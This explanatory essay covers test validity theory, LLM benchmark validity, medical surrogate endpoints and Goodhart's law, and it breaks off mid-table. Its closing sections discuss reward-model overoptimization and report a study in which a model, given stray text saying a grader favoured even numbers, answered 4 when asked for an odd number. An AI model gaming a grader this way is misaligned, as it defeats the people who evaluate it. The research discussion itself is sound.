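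Another of their examples shows how the support for a plausible theory can come entirely from the measurement method. In interviews with 57 people, Burwen and Campbell (1957) found a correlation of 0.64 between attitudes toward fathers and attitudes toward bosses. The interviews gave an even higher correlation, 0.76, between attitudes toward bosses and toward peers, who have no authority, so the first correlation is not good evidence that people have a general attitude toward authority. Burwen and Campbell also measured attitudes toward bosses with a checklist, and the results correlated −0.10 with those from the interviews.

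The method requires researchers to judge how independent their measures are. Two questionnaires are less independent than a questionnaire and a measure of sweating, and two AI judges built on similar language models may share more tendencies than their developers realize. What counts as method also depends on what the researcher is studying. A tendency to agree with any statement is a source of error when measuring anxiety, but a researcher studying suggestibility would want to measure it.

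### A place in a network of laws

Even if all the evidence about test X were in and most of it were favorable, theorists would still disagree about what it means to know that X measures anxiety. Cronbach and Meehl held that saying what something is means setting out the laws in which it occurs. They called the system of laws a nomological network. Some of the laws connect observable things, such as test scores and sweating. Others connect constructs to observable things or to other constructs. At least some of the laws must involve observations, or the theory would make no testable predictions.

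Knowing that X measures anxiety means knowing that its scores fit anxiety's place in this network, so nobody has to observe anxiety directly. Physicists likewise speak of the temperature of both the sun and a gas in a laboratory, though they measure the two by entirely different means, because a well-supported theory connects the measurements. Psychologists know only some of the laws about anxiety, so Cronbach and Meehl accept that psychologists do not yet know exactly what it is.

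A failed prediction leaves open what went wrong. If X were unrelated to tenseness, the test might be bad, the theory of anxiety might be wrong, or the study might have been poorly done. A researcher may revise the theory to fit the result, but must then check the revised theory against new data, because otherwise researchers could rescue any test by changing the meaning of its name.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, object that this account concerns meaning and correlation when it should concern reference and causes. Psychology's nomological networks are too loose to single out one attribute, so several constructs could fit the same results, as anxiety and general unhappiness do in the example. A more basic worry, which *Primacy of theory?* also describes, is that a test could count as valid because its correlations match a theory, even if the attribute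 in the theory doesn't exist. *Repositioning Construct Validity Theory* proposes giving up these networks for a different reason. It argues that researchers should focus on evaluating scientific theories and treat this as separate from validating tests.

Cronbach and Meehl had anticipated the complaint about looseness. They conceded that psychology's networks were crude and incomplete, but argued that even such a network gives a construct some meaning, and that each successful prediction of a new kind makes it less likely that a rival construct fits equally well. This is a fair answer to the objection that several constructs fit, since better discriminant evidence could separate anxiety from unhappiness, but it doesn't address the objection about existence. Cronbach and Meehl said that researchers adopt a construct and never demonstrate it to be "correct", which is what Borsboom and his coauthors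 find unsatisfactory.

### A justified interpretation and use

Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, shifted the focus from the construct to how people use scores. His *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) defines validity as an overall judgment of how well evidence and theory support the interpretations and actions that people base on scores. The testing profession's current definition also ties validity to a proposed use.

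*Validity arguments for patient-reported outcomes* describes how Michael Kane turned this into a two-step procedure. The tester first writes out every inference that leads from a person's answers to a decision, and then evaluates the evidence for each one. Kane's example was a test that assigns students to either calculus or a remedial algebra course. The decision assumes, among other things, that calculus requires algebra, that the test covers the algebra it requires, and that the remedial course teaches it. If the remedial course is useless, even a perfect measure of algebra does not justify sending anyone there. Messick adds an assumption that Kane's list omitted. Using a total score assumes that strength in one skill can make up for weakness in another, which may be wrong if calculus requires both.

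On this account, we know what test X measures when we can defend a stated interpretation of its scores for a stated purpose. A university that used X to offer students counseling would need to check for two main problems. The test can leave out part of the construct, as X would if it asked only about exams and ignored worry about health or money. Its scores can also reflect something irrelevant, as when difficult wording affects students who read English poorly. Messick notes that whether a factor is irrelevant depends on the claim. Reading skill contaminates scores on a test of subject knowledge, but it can help the same scores predict success in a job that involves reading.

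In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, the educational researcher Cizek objects that evidence for what a score means differs from evidence for how people may use it, and that the single word "validity" cannot cover both. An employer might use an accurate anxiety test to reject anxious applicants for no good reason, but it seems odd to say that the test therefore measures anxiety less well. Borsboom and colleagues similarly argued that validity should concern simply whether a test measures an attribute.

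Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, defends the combined definition, which treats interpretation and use as a single idea. Messick answers the objection more specifically, arguing that bad consequences count against validity only when they result from a fault in the measurement, such as irrelevant reading demands. Bad consequences of accurate scores are a problem of social policy. Messick thereby concedes much of Cizek's point, because this distinction separates the employer's misuse from the quality of the test. Testers still have a reason to study consequences, since they cannot tell in advance whether a harmful result comes from accurate or faulty scores.

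### A real attribute that causes the score

Borsboom and colleagues set two conditions for a valid test: the attribute it is meant to measure must exist, and differences in that attribute must cause differences in the scores. If "anxiety" is only a label for a collection of unrelated habits, then a test cannot measure it, however well the scores predict sweating.

This account separates measurement from prediction more sharply than the others. Two things can predict each other because a third causes both, even if neither measures the other. In *Rethinking psychological measurement*, Higgins, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) defend a causal definition partly because, they argue, it makes claims of validity easier to interpret, since the user of a score knows whether a researcher is claiming to measure something or only to forecast it.

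The philosopher Larroulet Philippi (2021) argues in *Valid for What?* that there is no fixed answer to how much of a score the attribute must cause for a test to be valid. If every difference in the attribute, and nothing else, had to affect the score, no intelligence test could be valid, because a test with a limited number of questions misses small differences and because mood and motivation also affect the result. Even a medical test that misses a few cases of a disease would fail. If the attribute only had to cause some of the differences in scores, almost anything further along a chain of causes would qualify. For example, if anxiety disturbs sleep and poor sleep leads to mistakes at work, a record of someone's mistakes would count as a valid measure of anxiety. Larroulet Philippi concludes that how valid an instrument is depends on the purpose of the measurement, whereas Borsboom and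 his coauthors wanted to keep purpose out of the definition.

Higgins and colleagues require a causal relationship "of sufficient strength". They also distinguish a procedure's potential to give valid measurements from the validity of the particular scores it produces. An anxiety questionnaire might have good potential and still produce worthless scores in a group that misunderstands the questions. The distinction deals well with differences between groups, but it is less clear that it answers Larroulet Philippi, because it doesn't specify what the relationship must be strong enough for.

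The three accounts conflict less than their proponents sometimes suggest. Larroulet Philippi distinguishes whether an instrument measures an attribute from whether anyone is justified in believing that it does, and takes Messick's definition to concern justification. A researcher can therefore hold that a real attribute must cause the scores, gather evidence for this by testing a network of predictions, and still ask Kane's questions before acting on the result.

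### The case for networks in language models

Researchers now credit language models with "reasoning" or "theory of mind" (the ability to work out what others think) because the models do well on benchmarks named after these abilities. Freiesleben (2026) argues in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* that Cronbach and Meehl's account gives the best foundation for such claims.

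Freiesleben rejects the causal account because it requires evidence that nobody has. It is unclear what it would mean for a model to have reasoning as an internal attribute, beyond behaving in the ways people associate with reasoning. Researchers who study models' internals have found mechanisms for narrow things, such as addition or facts about Paris, but none for reasoning as a whole. A defender of the causal account could answer that benchmarks therefore measure no ability at all. Freiesleben thinks this is too restrictive, since talk of abilities helps people describe and predict what models do. A defender could instead identify an ability with the behavior itself. But doing well on one kind of task does not cause a model to do well on another, so this leaves only a pattern of associations, much like a network.

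Freiesleben objects that Messick and Kane's approach offers little help in working out what a word like "reasoning" means. Kane himself held that inferences about theoretical constructs usually need a theoretical network to support them. Freiesleben expects Kane's questions to become more important later, when the constructs are clearer and people turn to the legal and ethical consequences of scores.

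Freiesleben recommends that researchers design a network before they design a benchmark. For reasoning, he would start from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which connects narrow tasks such as continuing a number sequence to broad abilities such as reasoning, and those abilities to a general factor. Researchers would build a separate benchmark for each task and combine the results into a reasoning score. Then they would compare many models to see whether this score rises with working memory, as the theory predicts, and has little relation to emotional intelligence. If a model had a very high reasoning score and very poor working memory, there would be a problem with the benchmarks or the theory, and he would usually suspect the benchmarks first.

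Freiesleben also answers the objection that psychology's networks are too loose to identify anything. Psychologists can seldom persuade the same people to take dozens of tests, but researchers can easily run dozens of benchmarks on the same model, which makes a detailed network feasible. This does not make the human theory right for models, and Freiesleben acknowledges that reasoning may relate to other abilities differently in models than in people. If it does, a mismatch between the human theory and benchmark scores might reflect a real difference between models and people, which researchers could miss by following his advice to blame the benchmarks.

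Freiesleben's case against the causal account is also stronger for broad abilities than for narrow internal signals. Researchers can alter a model's activations and observe what changes, an experiment that psychologists cannot perform on anxiety. It may be reasonable to ask for causal evidence for a probe meant to measure one specific property.

### Predictions where nobody has measured a correlation

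Construct validity matters even to someone who needs only a forecast if, as Cronbach and Meehl argued, some forecasts require a construct. Their counselor has to fall back on general knowledge of anxiety when no study has correlated test X with, say, how students cope with a first job.

Spiker and McCandless had instead proposed replacing talk of constructs with a list of everything each test predicts. An older test's list could be applied to a new test if the two gave the same results. Cronbach and Meehl answered that this works only if the two tests correlate so highly that there are no reliable differences between them. Otherwise, researchers would have to check every outcome again for every test.

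Cronbach and Meehl's best illustration is the MMPI's psychopathic personality scale, which its builders developed on hospital patients with that diagnosis. In later studies, Minnesota hunters who had carelessly shot someone scored higher than other hunters. High school students whose classmates considered them irresponsible scored more than one standard deviation higher than those considered responsible. Professional actors also scored high, and supervisors described high-scoring nurses as "not shy" and unafraid of mental patients. According to Cronbach and Meehl, any clinician with some knowledge of the MMPI would have guessed these results, though no simple description of behavior covers both careless hunters and actors.

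The example is less conclusive than it looks. Cronbach and Meehl chose it after the results were known, and they do not report how many of the clinicians' guesses about other groups were wrong. An idea of psychopathic personality vague enough to include actors could fit many results. A better test would be to write down predictions for many groups and then count the failures.

General concepts can also mislead. In another of their invented examples, a researcher finds that tests of vocabulary, arithmetic, general information and seeing similarities all correlate, and concludes that intelligence is skill with words. People who score badly also express themselves poorly and misread complicated directions, which supports this conclusion. But a block task that the examiner explains in mime turns out to measure the same thing. The researcher's concept had led to a wrong prediction about a kind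 of task that nobody had tried.

The argument from new situations therefore supports only the conclusion that someone who predicts beyond the data needs some idea of what the old and new cases share, and evidence that predictions based on this idea have been accurate before. The idea need not include a theory of hidden causes. Cronbach and Meehl allow that a construct may be little more than a summary of behaviors that go together. They use the Strong interest test to show how trust in such an idea can grow. The test is based on the theory that young people will be satisfied in an occupation if they share the interests of those already happy in it. If its engineering score predicts students' careers many years later, that gives little reason to trust the art score. But if thirty of its scores predicted careers, it would be unreasonable to have no confidence in the thirty-first.

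Unlike a counselor, AI developers can often avoid this problem by collecting labelled examples from the new situation and measuring the correlation there. The argument is stronger when the situation has not yet occurred, or when nobody can determine the right answer once it does.

### When the criterion measures the wrong thing

An accurate forecast can also mislead if the criterion does not measure what its users think it does. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a psychologist who checks a drawing test for "compulsive rigidity" against a psychiatrist's ratings. The psychiatrist rated one seemingly easygoing patient as rigid, partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter. The psychologist has no reason to treat the blotter as better evidence of rigidity than the drawing, and calling the rating "the criterion" does not make it more accurate. If the test and the ratings correlate, the psychologist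 can sensibly conclude that they have something in common. Messick likewise writes that such a correlation bears on the construct validity of the predictor and the criterion together.

American hospitals and insurers use commercial software to find patients who need extra help managing complex illnesses. Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers, Christine Vogeli and Sendhil Mullainathan examined a widely used product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). The software used a patient's insurance records from one year to predict their medical costs for the next. It did not use race as an input. Patients with scores in the top 3% qualified automatically for the extra-help program.

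The researchers studied 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital. Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, so the score treated the two groups alike as a forecast of cost. But it understated black patients' need relative to that of white patients. At the cutoff for automatic entry, black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, about 26% more than the average of 3.8 for white patients. Blood pressure readings and laboratory results also showed that black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score.

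The reason was that the health system spent about $1,800 less a year on black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The researchers suggest that poorer access to care and differences in treatment explain much of this gap. They also simulated a fairer rule that replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker black patients below it. This raised the share of black patients in the automatic group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

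Someone who thinks that prediction suffices can reply that the developers should have picked a better criterion. When the researchers trained a model to predict costs, black patients made up 14.1% of the top group. When they trained one to predict the number of active chronic conditions, the share was 26.7%. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in a national sample of about 3.7 million patients. Working with the researchers, it found that an index combining predicted health with predicted cost removed 84% of the excess illness among black patients at a given score.

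But checking predictions against costs could not have shown that cost was the wrong criterion. For that, the researchers needed a concept of medical need distinct from spending, and other ways to measure it. The number of recorded illnesses is also an imperfect measure, because it will understate how ill black patients are if they see doctors less often. It therefore matters that several measures agreed, including laboratory results. Campbell and Fiske's warning about shared methods also applies, because the software's inputs and its criterion both reflected how much care patients had received.

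### The thermometer

Temperature is the standard counterexample to the demand that people understand a signal before they rely on it. In Cronbach and Meehl's account, the idea of temperature began with the observation that some objects feel hotter than others. Touch was the original criterion, and the height of a mercury column was an unexplained signal that correlated with it. Today, when a thermometer reading conflicts with how hot an object feels, people trust the thermometer.

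The thermometer gained this position largely without a theory of heat. Different observers agreed on its readings more closely than on how hot something felt. Samples of the same material melted at almost the same reading every time, and the pressure of a gas rose almost in a straight line with the mercury. Thermometers were in use from the seventeenth century, about two hundred years before physicists established the kinetic theory, which explains heat as the motion of tiny particles.

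Researchers also improved the instruments before they had the explanation. Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004) describes how Henri Victor Regnault compared thermometers in the 1840s without relying on any theory of heat, by checking whether instruments of the same type agreed with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed by several degrees at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed more closely.

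The example shows that a signal can deserve trust before anyone can explain it, and can even be used to correct the criterion it was first judged by. But correlation with touch alone could never have justified preferring the thermometer to touch, because every disagreement between the two would have counted as the thermometer's error. Melting points and gas pressure gave scientists something else to check both against. In Cronbach and Meehl's terms, the thermometer then had a place in a network, although the part of the network that explained it was still missing.

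Cronbach and Meehl thought that intelligence tests had followed the same path. Alfred Binet's test first gained acceptance because its scores tended to agree with teachers' judgments of their pupils. By 1955, if three teachers said a child with an IQ of 135 was stupid, psychologists would ask what had distorted the teachers' judgment or held back the child's work. The comparison overstates the support for intelligence tests, which have nothing as regular as a melting point behind them and no counterpart to the kinetic theory.

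A hallucination detector is at an even earlier stage. When its result differs from the verdict of a model that has searched the web, either could be wrong, but a developer who has only those verdicts has to treat them as correct every time. Researchers can plant errors in passages and use those passages as an independent check, somewhat as melting points were used, because the right answer does not depend on the search.

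## Surrogate endpoints in medicine and the causal conditions for replacing an outcome

In a medical trial, a surrogate endpoint is a laboratory or bodily measure that takes the place of what patients mainly want, which is to live longer or feel better. For example, doctors often give a drug to lower a patient's blood pressure or shrink a tumor and count that change as a success.

Surrogate endpoints save time. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an early breast cancer in which a fifth of patients relapse or die within about 6 years, but it takes about 13 years for a fifth to die. A trial that counts relapses as well as deaths might finish in half the time of one that counts only deaths.

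The employer with the block test only chose among applicants and did not try to change their skill with blocks. A doctor tries to change the measurement itself, and a correlation among untreated patients is not enough to predict what will then happen to the outcome.

### Four reasons for a correlation

The effect of deliberately raising or lowering a signal depends on why it correlates with the outcome. There are four basic reasons it might, and several can hold at once.

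The signal may cause the outcome. High blood pressure, for example, damages blood vessels, so lowering it prevents strokes. Treating the signal works in this case, provided that the treatment does not harm the patient in some other way.

The outcome may cause the signal, as infection causes fever. The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance *Expedited Program for Serious Conditions* (2024) notes that lowering an infected patient's temperature with a fever-reducing drug does not predict any effect on the disease. Similarly, warming a thermometer in your hand raises the reading but not the temperature of the room. Fever is still useful for monitoring an infection as long as nobody changes the patient's temperature directly.

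A third factor may cause both the signal and the outcome (*signal ← shared cause → outcome*). People with high levels of HDL, the "good" cholesterol, have fewer heart attacks, but drugs that raise HDL have not had the expected benefits. One possible reason is that exercise, weight and other factors affect both HDL and heart attack risk, in which case raising HDL with a drug would leave those factors unchanged. Researchers can adjust for the shared causes they have measured, but not for the ones they don't know about.

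Finally, the correlation may come from how cases entered the data (*signal → inclusion ← outcome*). The statistician Joseph Berkson described this problem in hospital records in 1946. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people have gallstones, 100 have diabetes, and the two are unrelated, so 10 people have both. A hospital admits all 190 people who have either condition. Among the 100 patients with gallstones, 10% have diabetes. The other 90 all have diabetes, because they would not have been admitted otherwise. Gallstones therefore seem to protect against diabetes in the hospital's records, but giving someone gallstones would not lower their risk of diabetes. Range restriction, which hid part of a hiring test's validity, is a related effect that also comes from looking only at selected cases.

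A correlation of 0.50 is compatible with all four structures, and only in the first does pushing on the signal move the outcome.

### Prentice's criterion

In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal standard for surrogates. As Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, explain, Prentice wanted a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate to serve also as a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. His main condition is

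$$P(T\mid S,Z)=P(T\mid S)$$

where $T$ is the outcome, $S$ the surrogate and $Z$ the treatment a patient received. (Prentice wrote it for the rate at which events such as deaths occur over time.) In words, once we know a patient's surrogate value, knowing which treatment the patient received tells us nothing more about the outcome. The surrogate also has to predict the outcome, so $P(T\mid S)\neq P(T)$. A correlation between surrogate and outcome is evidence only for this second requirement.

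In a hypothetical trial with 1,000 patients in each arm, a heart marker returns to normal in 200 patients on placebo and 800 on the drug. In the placebo arm, 5% of patients whose marker returns to normal die, as do 10% of those whose marker stays abnormal. If the drug affects survival only through the marker, the same two death rates apply in the drug arm. If the drug is also toxic, and this adds five percentage points to each rate, the rates in the drug arm are 10% and 15%.

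| | Patients | Deaths if the drug works only through the marker | Deaths if the drug is also toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo, normal marker | 200 | 10 | 10 |
| Placebo, abnormal marker | 800 | 80 | 80 |
| Drug, normal marker | 800 | 40 | 80 |
| Drug, abnormal marker | 200 | 20 | 30 |
| Total on placebo | 1,000 | 90 | 90 |
| Total on drug | 1,000 | 60 | 110 |

The toxic drug produces what statisticians call the surrogate paradox. The drug normalizes the marker in 600 more patients, and in both arms patients with a normal marker die less often than those with an abnormal one, yet the drug raises total deaths from 90 to 110. The drug fails Prentice's condition because a patient with a normal marker has a 5% risk of death on placebo and 10% on the drug.

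Few surrogates can meet the condition. Any effect of the drug that bypasses the surrogate violates it, even a helpful one, and *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls the standard very high and probably unrealistic. The condition is also hard to test, because a study can only fail to find a remaining effect of treatment, and small studies can easily miss a real one. Randomizing who receives the drug also doesn't ensure that patients with normal markers are comparable across the two groups. The 200 placebo patients whose markers recovered without the drug may have been healthier from the start, in which case a harmless drug could appear to raise the death rate among patients with normal markers. According to *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events*, a marker that meets the condition for one treatment may fail it for another.

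### The heart-rhythm drugs

The best-known case of the paradox involves premature heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart. People who have had a heart attack often have them, and those who do are more likely to die suddenly. Drugs such as encainide and flecainide suppress these beats, and many doctors prescribed them in the hope of preventing deaths.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, tested this from June 1987 at 27 centers. It enrolled people who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier, had at least six premature beats an hour, and felt few or no symptoms from them. Each patient first took one or more of three study drugs openly. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), a drug suppressed the beats in 1,727 of the first 2,309 patients. Only these patients went on to the main trial, where they were randomly assigned to the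 active drug or a placebo, and neither they nor their doctors knew which. The surrogate had therefore already improved on a study drug in everyone who took encainide or flecainide in the main trial.

The researchers stopped both drugs in April 1989. After an average of ten months, the final count of deaths was:

| | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from irregular heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
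| Other heart deaths | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The trial continued with the third drug, moricizine, until August 1991, when the researchers stopped it early because moricizine was also causing excess deaths, according to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a copy of the trial's registry entry.

Muscle damaged by a heart attack may produce both premature beats and fatal rhythms, which could explain why suppressing the beats did not save lives. But a shared cause alone would have left the death rate unchanged, so the drugs most likely did harm in some other way. The final paper, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991), states that the mechanism remained unknown. Fainting, heart failure and other nonfatal problems were about equally common in both groups, so doctors watching for side effects would have had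 little warning, and the harm became clear only when deaths were compared in a randomized trial.

### A surrogate that held up

Blood pressure has a much better record. In 2016 Dena Ettehad and colleagues pooled 123 trials with about 614,000 participants and found that each 10-point drop in systolic pressure (the higher of the two readings) reduced strokes by about 27% and deaths from any cause by about 13%.

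The variety of the drugs is as important as the number of patients. Some make the kidneys remove more salt and water, some slow the heart, and some relax the blood vessels. Their side effects also differ, so they are unlikely to all prevent strokes by some other route that happens to accompany lower blood pressure. But blood pressure does not capture all of a drug's effects. In 2000, the researchers running ALLHAT, a large American trial, stopped giving doxazosin because patients taking it were about twice as likely to develop heart failure as those on an older drug. That difference was much larger than the small difference in blood pressure between the two groups would suggest.

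### How the FDA grades surrogates

The FDA sorts candidate surrogates by the strength of the evidence that they predict benefit. A validated surrogate, such as blood pressure, is known to predict benefit and can support ordinary approval. A surrogate that is only "reasonably likely" to predict benefit may still support accelerated approval, a provisional route that the agency created in 1992, during the AIDS crisis. This route is generally open to drugs for serious conditions that lack good treatments. A surrogate with weaker evidence cannot support either kind of approval.

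The agency describes "reasonably likely" as a judgment about both biology and data. It considers how well scientists understand the disease and the surrogate's part in it, whether the surrogate correlates with the outcome, and whether other drugs' effects on the surrogate have predicted benefit. It warns that a correlation does not establish that a drug's effects will be favorable, citing the premature beats and HDL. The strongest support usually comes from trials in which treatments helped patients and larger changes in the surrogate went with larger benefits.

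A company that receives accelerated approval must run a confirmatory trial to verify the drug's benefit. Under a 2022 law, the FDA can require this trial to be underway before approval and can use a faster procedure to withdraw the drug if the trial fails. The FDA's *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025) warns that the longer a toxic drug stays on sale without verification, the more patients it may harm without helping them.

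### How often the benefit appeared

Most of the evidence concerns cancer, where the usual surrogates are tumor shrinkage and progression-free survival, the time until the tumor grows or the patient dies. Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, followed 90 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval from 2012 to 2020. By November 2024, the FDA considered the benefit verified for 51 of them, trials were still running for 23, and the other 16 were off the market. Trials had shown that patients lived longer for 27 of the 90 uses and had not shown a survival gain for 30. The effect on survival was unknown for the other 33.

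The gap between 51 and 27 exists partly because the FDA often accepts another surrogate as confirmation. AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) describes a Harvard study of 48 uses that moved from accelerated to regular approval. Longer survival supported 40% of these conversions, progression-free survival 44%, and tumor shrinkage 15%. Of 46 uses with at least five years for confirmation, 63% had regular approval but only 43% had shown a clinical benefit.

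The other drugs may still be useful. A patient may value better quality of life, which many trials don't report. Survival gains are also hard to detect when patients in the comparison group switch to the new drug after their cancer grows (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026, *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*). The program accepts some failures in exchange for speed, and the successes can be large. Naci and colleagues estimate that early access gave older Americans on Medicare about 76,000 extra years of life by 2022. But three of the 90 approvals account for 68% of those years, and more than half of the patients received drugs for uses with no demonstrated survival benefit.

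It can also take years to discover that a surrogate has failed. On September 30, 2026, the FDA withdrew its accelerated approval of Zepzelca for patients whose small cell lung cancer had grown during or after chemotherapy. It had approved this use in 2020 because the drug shrank tumors. *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer* (Attobrah, 2026) reports that the confirmatory trial did not show longer survival. *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) reports that many other studies the FDA has ordered are behind schedule or overdue.

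### Checking a surrogate across trials

Buyse and colleagues separate two questions that a single correlation conflates: whether patients with better surrogate values have better outcomes, and whether treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more. Researchers can answer the first question from medical records, but the second requires several randomized trials.

For the second question, each trial supplies one point on a graph. Its horizontal position is the treatment's effect on the surrogate, $\alpha_i$, and its vertical position is the effect on the outcome, $\beta_i$. Researchers fit a line through the points:

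$$\beta_i=a+b\,\alpha_i+e_i$$

The trial-level $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the $\beta_i$ that the line accounts for. If it is near 1, a new treatment's effect on the surrogate should predict its effect on the outcome well.

The two questions can have very different answers. For some breast cancers, doctors give drugs before surgery and then check the removed tissue for remaining cancer. Across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, those with no remaining cancer had relapses and similar events at less than half the rate of the others. But the trial-level $R^2$ was 0.03, so how much a treatment raised the share of cancer-free patients predicted almost nothing about how much it reduced relapses. Shared causes can produce this pattern, since patients with less dangerous tumors tend to do well on both measures. Doctors' reactions can produce it too. If they give stronger treatment after surgery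 to patients with remaining cancer, those patients catch up, and even a surrogate that causes the outcome will look useless at the trial level.

Time to relapse or death was a much better surrogate for survival in the early breast cancer described above. Across eight trials with 21,480 patients, the trial-level $R^2$ was 0.85 after the researchers left out one outlying trial. Some of this agreement is automatic because a death counts toward both measures, but the agreement is still strong enough to make the surrogate useful.

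A high trial-level $R^2$ supports a forecast without a full account of the mechanism, but Buyse and colleagues stress that it does not prove that the surrogate lies on the causal path from treatment to outcome. This reasoning is close to Meehl's defense of unexplained test items, except that the evidence comes from comparing treatments instead of people. The accuracy of Yeung and Ramaswamy's arithmetic probe, which failed as a reward, was equivalent only to patient-level evidence. The counterpart of several drug trials would be several training runs that change a score in different ways, with the real outcome checked after each.

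### When a new kind of treatment appears

A line fitted to the results of past trials describes the treatments in those trials. A drug that works in a new way may have side effects that none of them had, or may change the surrogate through a mechanism that does not affect the outcome. The FDA therefore gives more weight to evidence from drugs in the same or a closely related class. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* makes the more general point that passing the standard statistical checks does not fully rule out the surrogate paradox.

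The relationship can also weaken when the available treatments change. In advanced colorectal cancer, the trial-level $R^2$ between progression-free survival and overall survival was 0.98 in ten trials from a period when patients whose tumors grew had few other treatments. In a later set of 22 trials, it was 0.46. Buyse and colleagues suggest that better treatments after progression may be one reason, since a patient whose tumor grows early can now live longer.

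Uncertainty in the predicted effect matters even for familiar treatments. Weir and Taylor describe the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest improvement in the surrogate that would justify predicting any benefit in the final outcome. Suppose past trials suggest that each 10% cut in relapses reduces deaths by 5%, and that predictions for a new trial can be off by 10 percentage points either way. A drug that cuts relapses by 12% then has a predicted effect on deaths between a 16% reduction and a 4% increase. It would have to cut relapses by more than 20% for the whole range to be a reduction in deaths.

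The size of the effect caused a dispute over Exondys 51, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. Boys with this disease make almost none of the muscle protein dystrophin. People with a milder disease typically have 10% to 50% of the normal level, and key FDA staff thought that a drug would need to raise dystrophin to at least 10% to be reasonably likely to help. In 2016 the agency approved Exondys 51 although patients in its trials had reached less than 1%. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that the company did not produce the confirmatory data on time and still sells the drug. In 2025 the company published trials in which two related drugs did not differ significantly from placebo in how well patients climbed stairs.

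For rare diseases, there may be no earlier trials from which to estimate how a treatment's effect on the surrogate relates to its effect on the outcome. The FDA then relies more on understanding how the disease works, which parallels Cronbach and Meehl's argument that forecasts for new situations need a theory. This works only if the understanding is correct, and a plausible account may not be, as CAST showed for the belief that suppressing premature heartbeats would save lives.

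## What happens to a correlation when a system is optimized against the signal

Doctors know which drug they are giving and can study how it changes a surrogate. Developers who train a model on a score have less control, because training repeatedly makes high-scoring outputs more likely, whatever raised their scores. A reward model's scores can match people's judgments well before training and poorly afterwards, because the trained model writes different answers.

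The general observation is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made it about British monetary policy in 1975. It is usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Donald Campbell, who worked with Fiske on separating traits from methods, had made a similar point about social reforms in 1969. The law is too strong if taken literally, since the employer who hired the top tenth of applicants made a target of their test scores and still gained 21 good workers. A developer needs to know how much optimization a signal can withstand and how it will fail beyond that point.

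### Four kinds of failure

In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided Goodhart's law into four variants: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) applies these variants to reward models.

Regressional failure happens because every proxy contains some error. Suppose a reward model's score is an answer's true quality $X$ plus an independent error $Z$, with both following bell curves around zero. The expected quality of an answer that scores $s$ is

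$$E[X\mid X+Z=s]=s\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

If quality and error vary equally, an answer that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better in quality, because high scores reflect lucky errors as much as quality. The score overstates the benefit, but choosing higher-scoring answers still helps.

In extremal failure, a relation that holds among ordinary outputs breaks down among unusual ones. If longer answers were nearly always better in the comparisons people judged, a reward model may learn to score longer answers higher. A language model trained on those scores can then write answers far longer than any that people judged, at lengths where more text no longer helps. Gao and colleagues saw trained models write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

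Causal failure occurs when the proxy and the outcome share a cause, as HDL cholesterol and heart attacks may. For example, informative answers tend to be both long and good, so length predicts quality, but padding an answer makes it longer without adding information.

Adversarial failure occurs when the system under evaluation exploits the scoring. In 2022, Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues describe asking an OpenAI model for a random odd number while stray text beside the request indicated that a grader would reward even ones. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

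### Choosing the best of n answers

The simplest way to optimize against a proxy is best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes $n$ answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Suppose that proxy score and true value both have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that they are jointly normal (they follow a two-dimensional bell curve) with correlation $r$. An answer with proxy score $x$ then has an expected true value of $rx$, so the expected gain from choosing the best of $n$ is

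$$r\times E[\max(Z_1,\dots,Z_n)]$$

where the $Z_i$ are independent draws from a standard bell curve. The expected maximum is 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. With a correlation of 0.60, the gains are 0.92, 1.50 and 1.94. Each tenfold increase in candidates adds less than the one before, but more selection never hurts.

Now suppose that one output in 1,000 is an exploit, with a proxy score of +5 and a true value of −3, while the rest still have a correlation of 0.60. Because exploits are so rare, the correlation over all outputs falls only to about 0.58. But best-of-n selects an exploit almost every time one appears among the candidates.

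| Candidates | Chance that at least one is an exploit | Average proxy score of the chosen answer | True gain without exploits | True gain with exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
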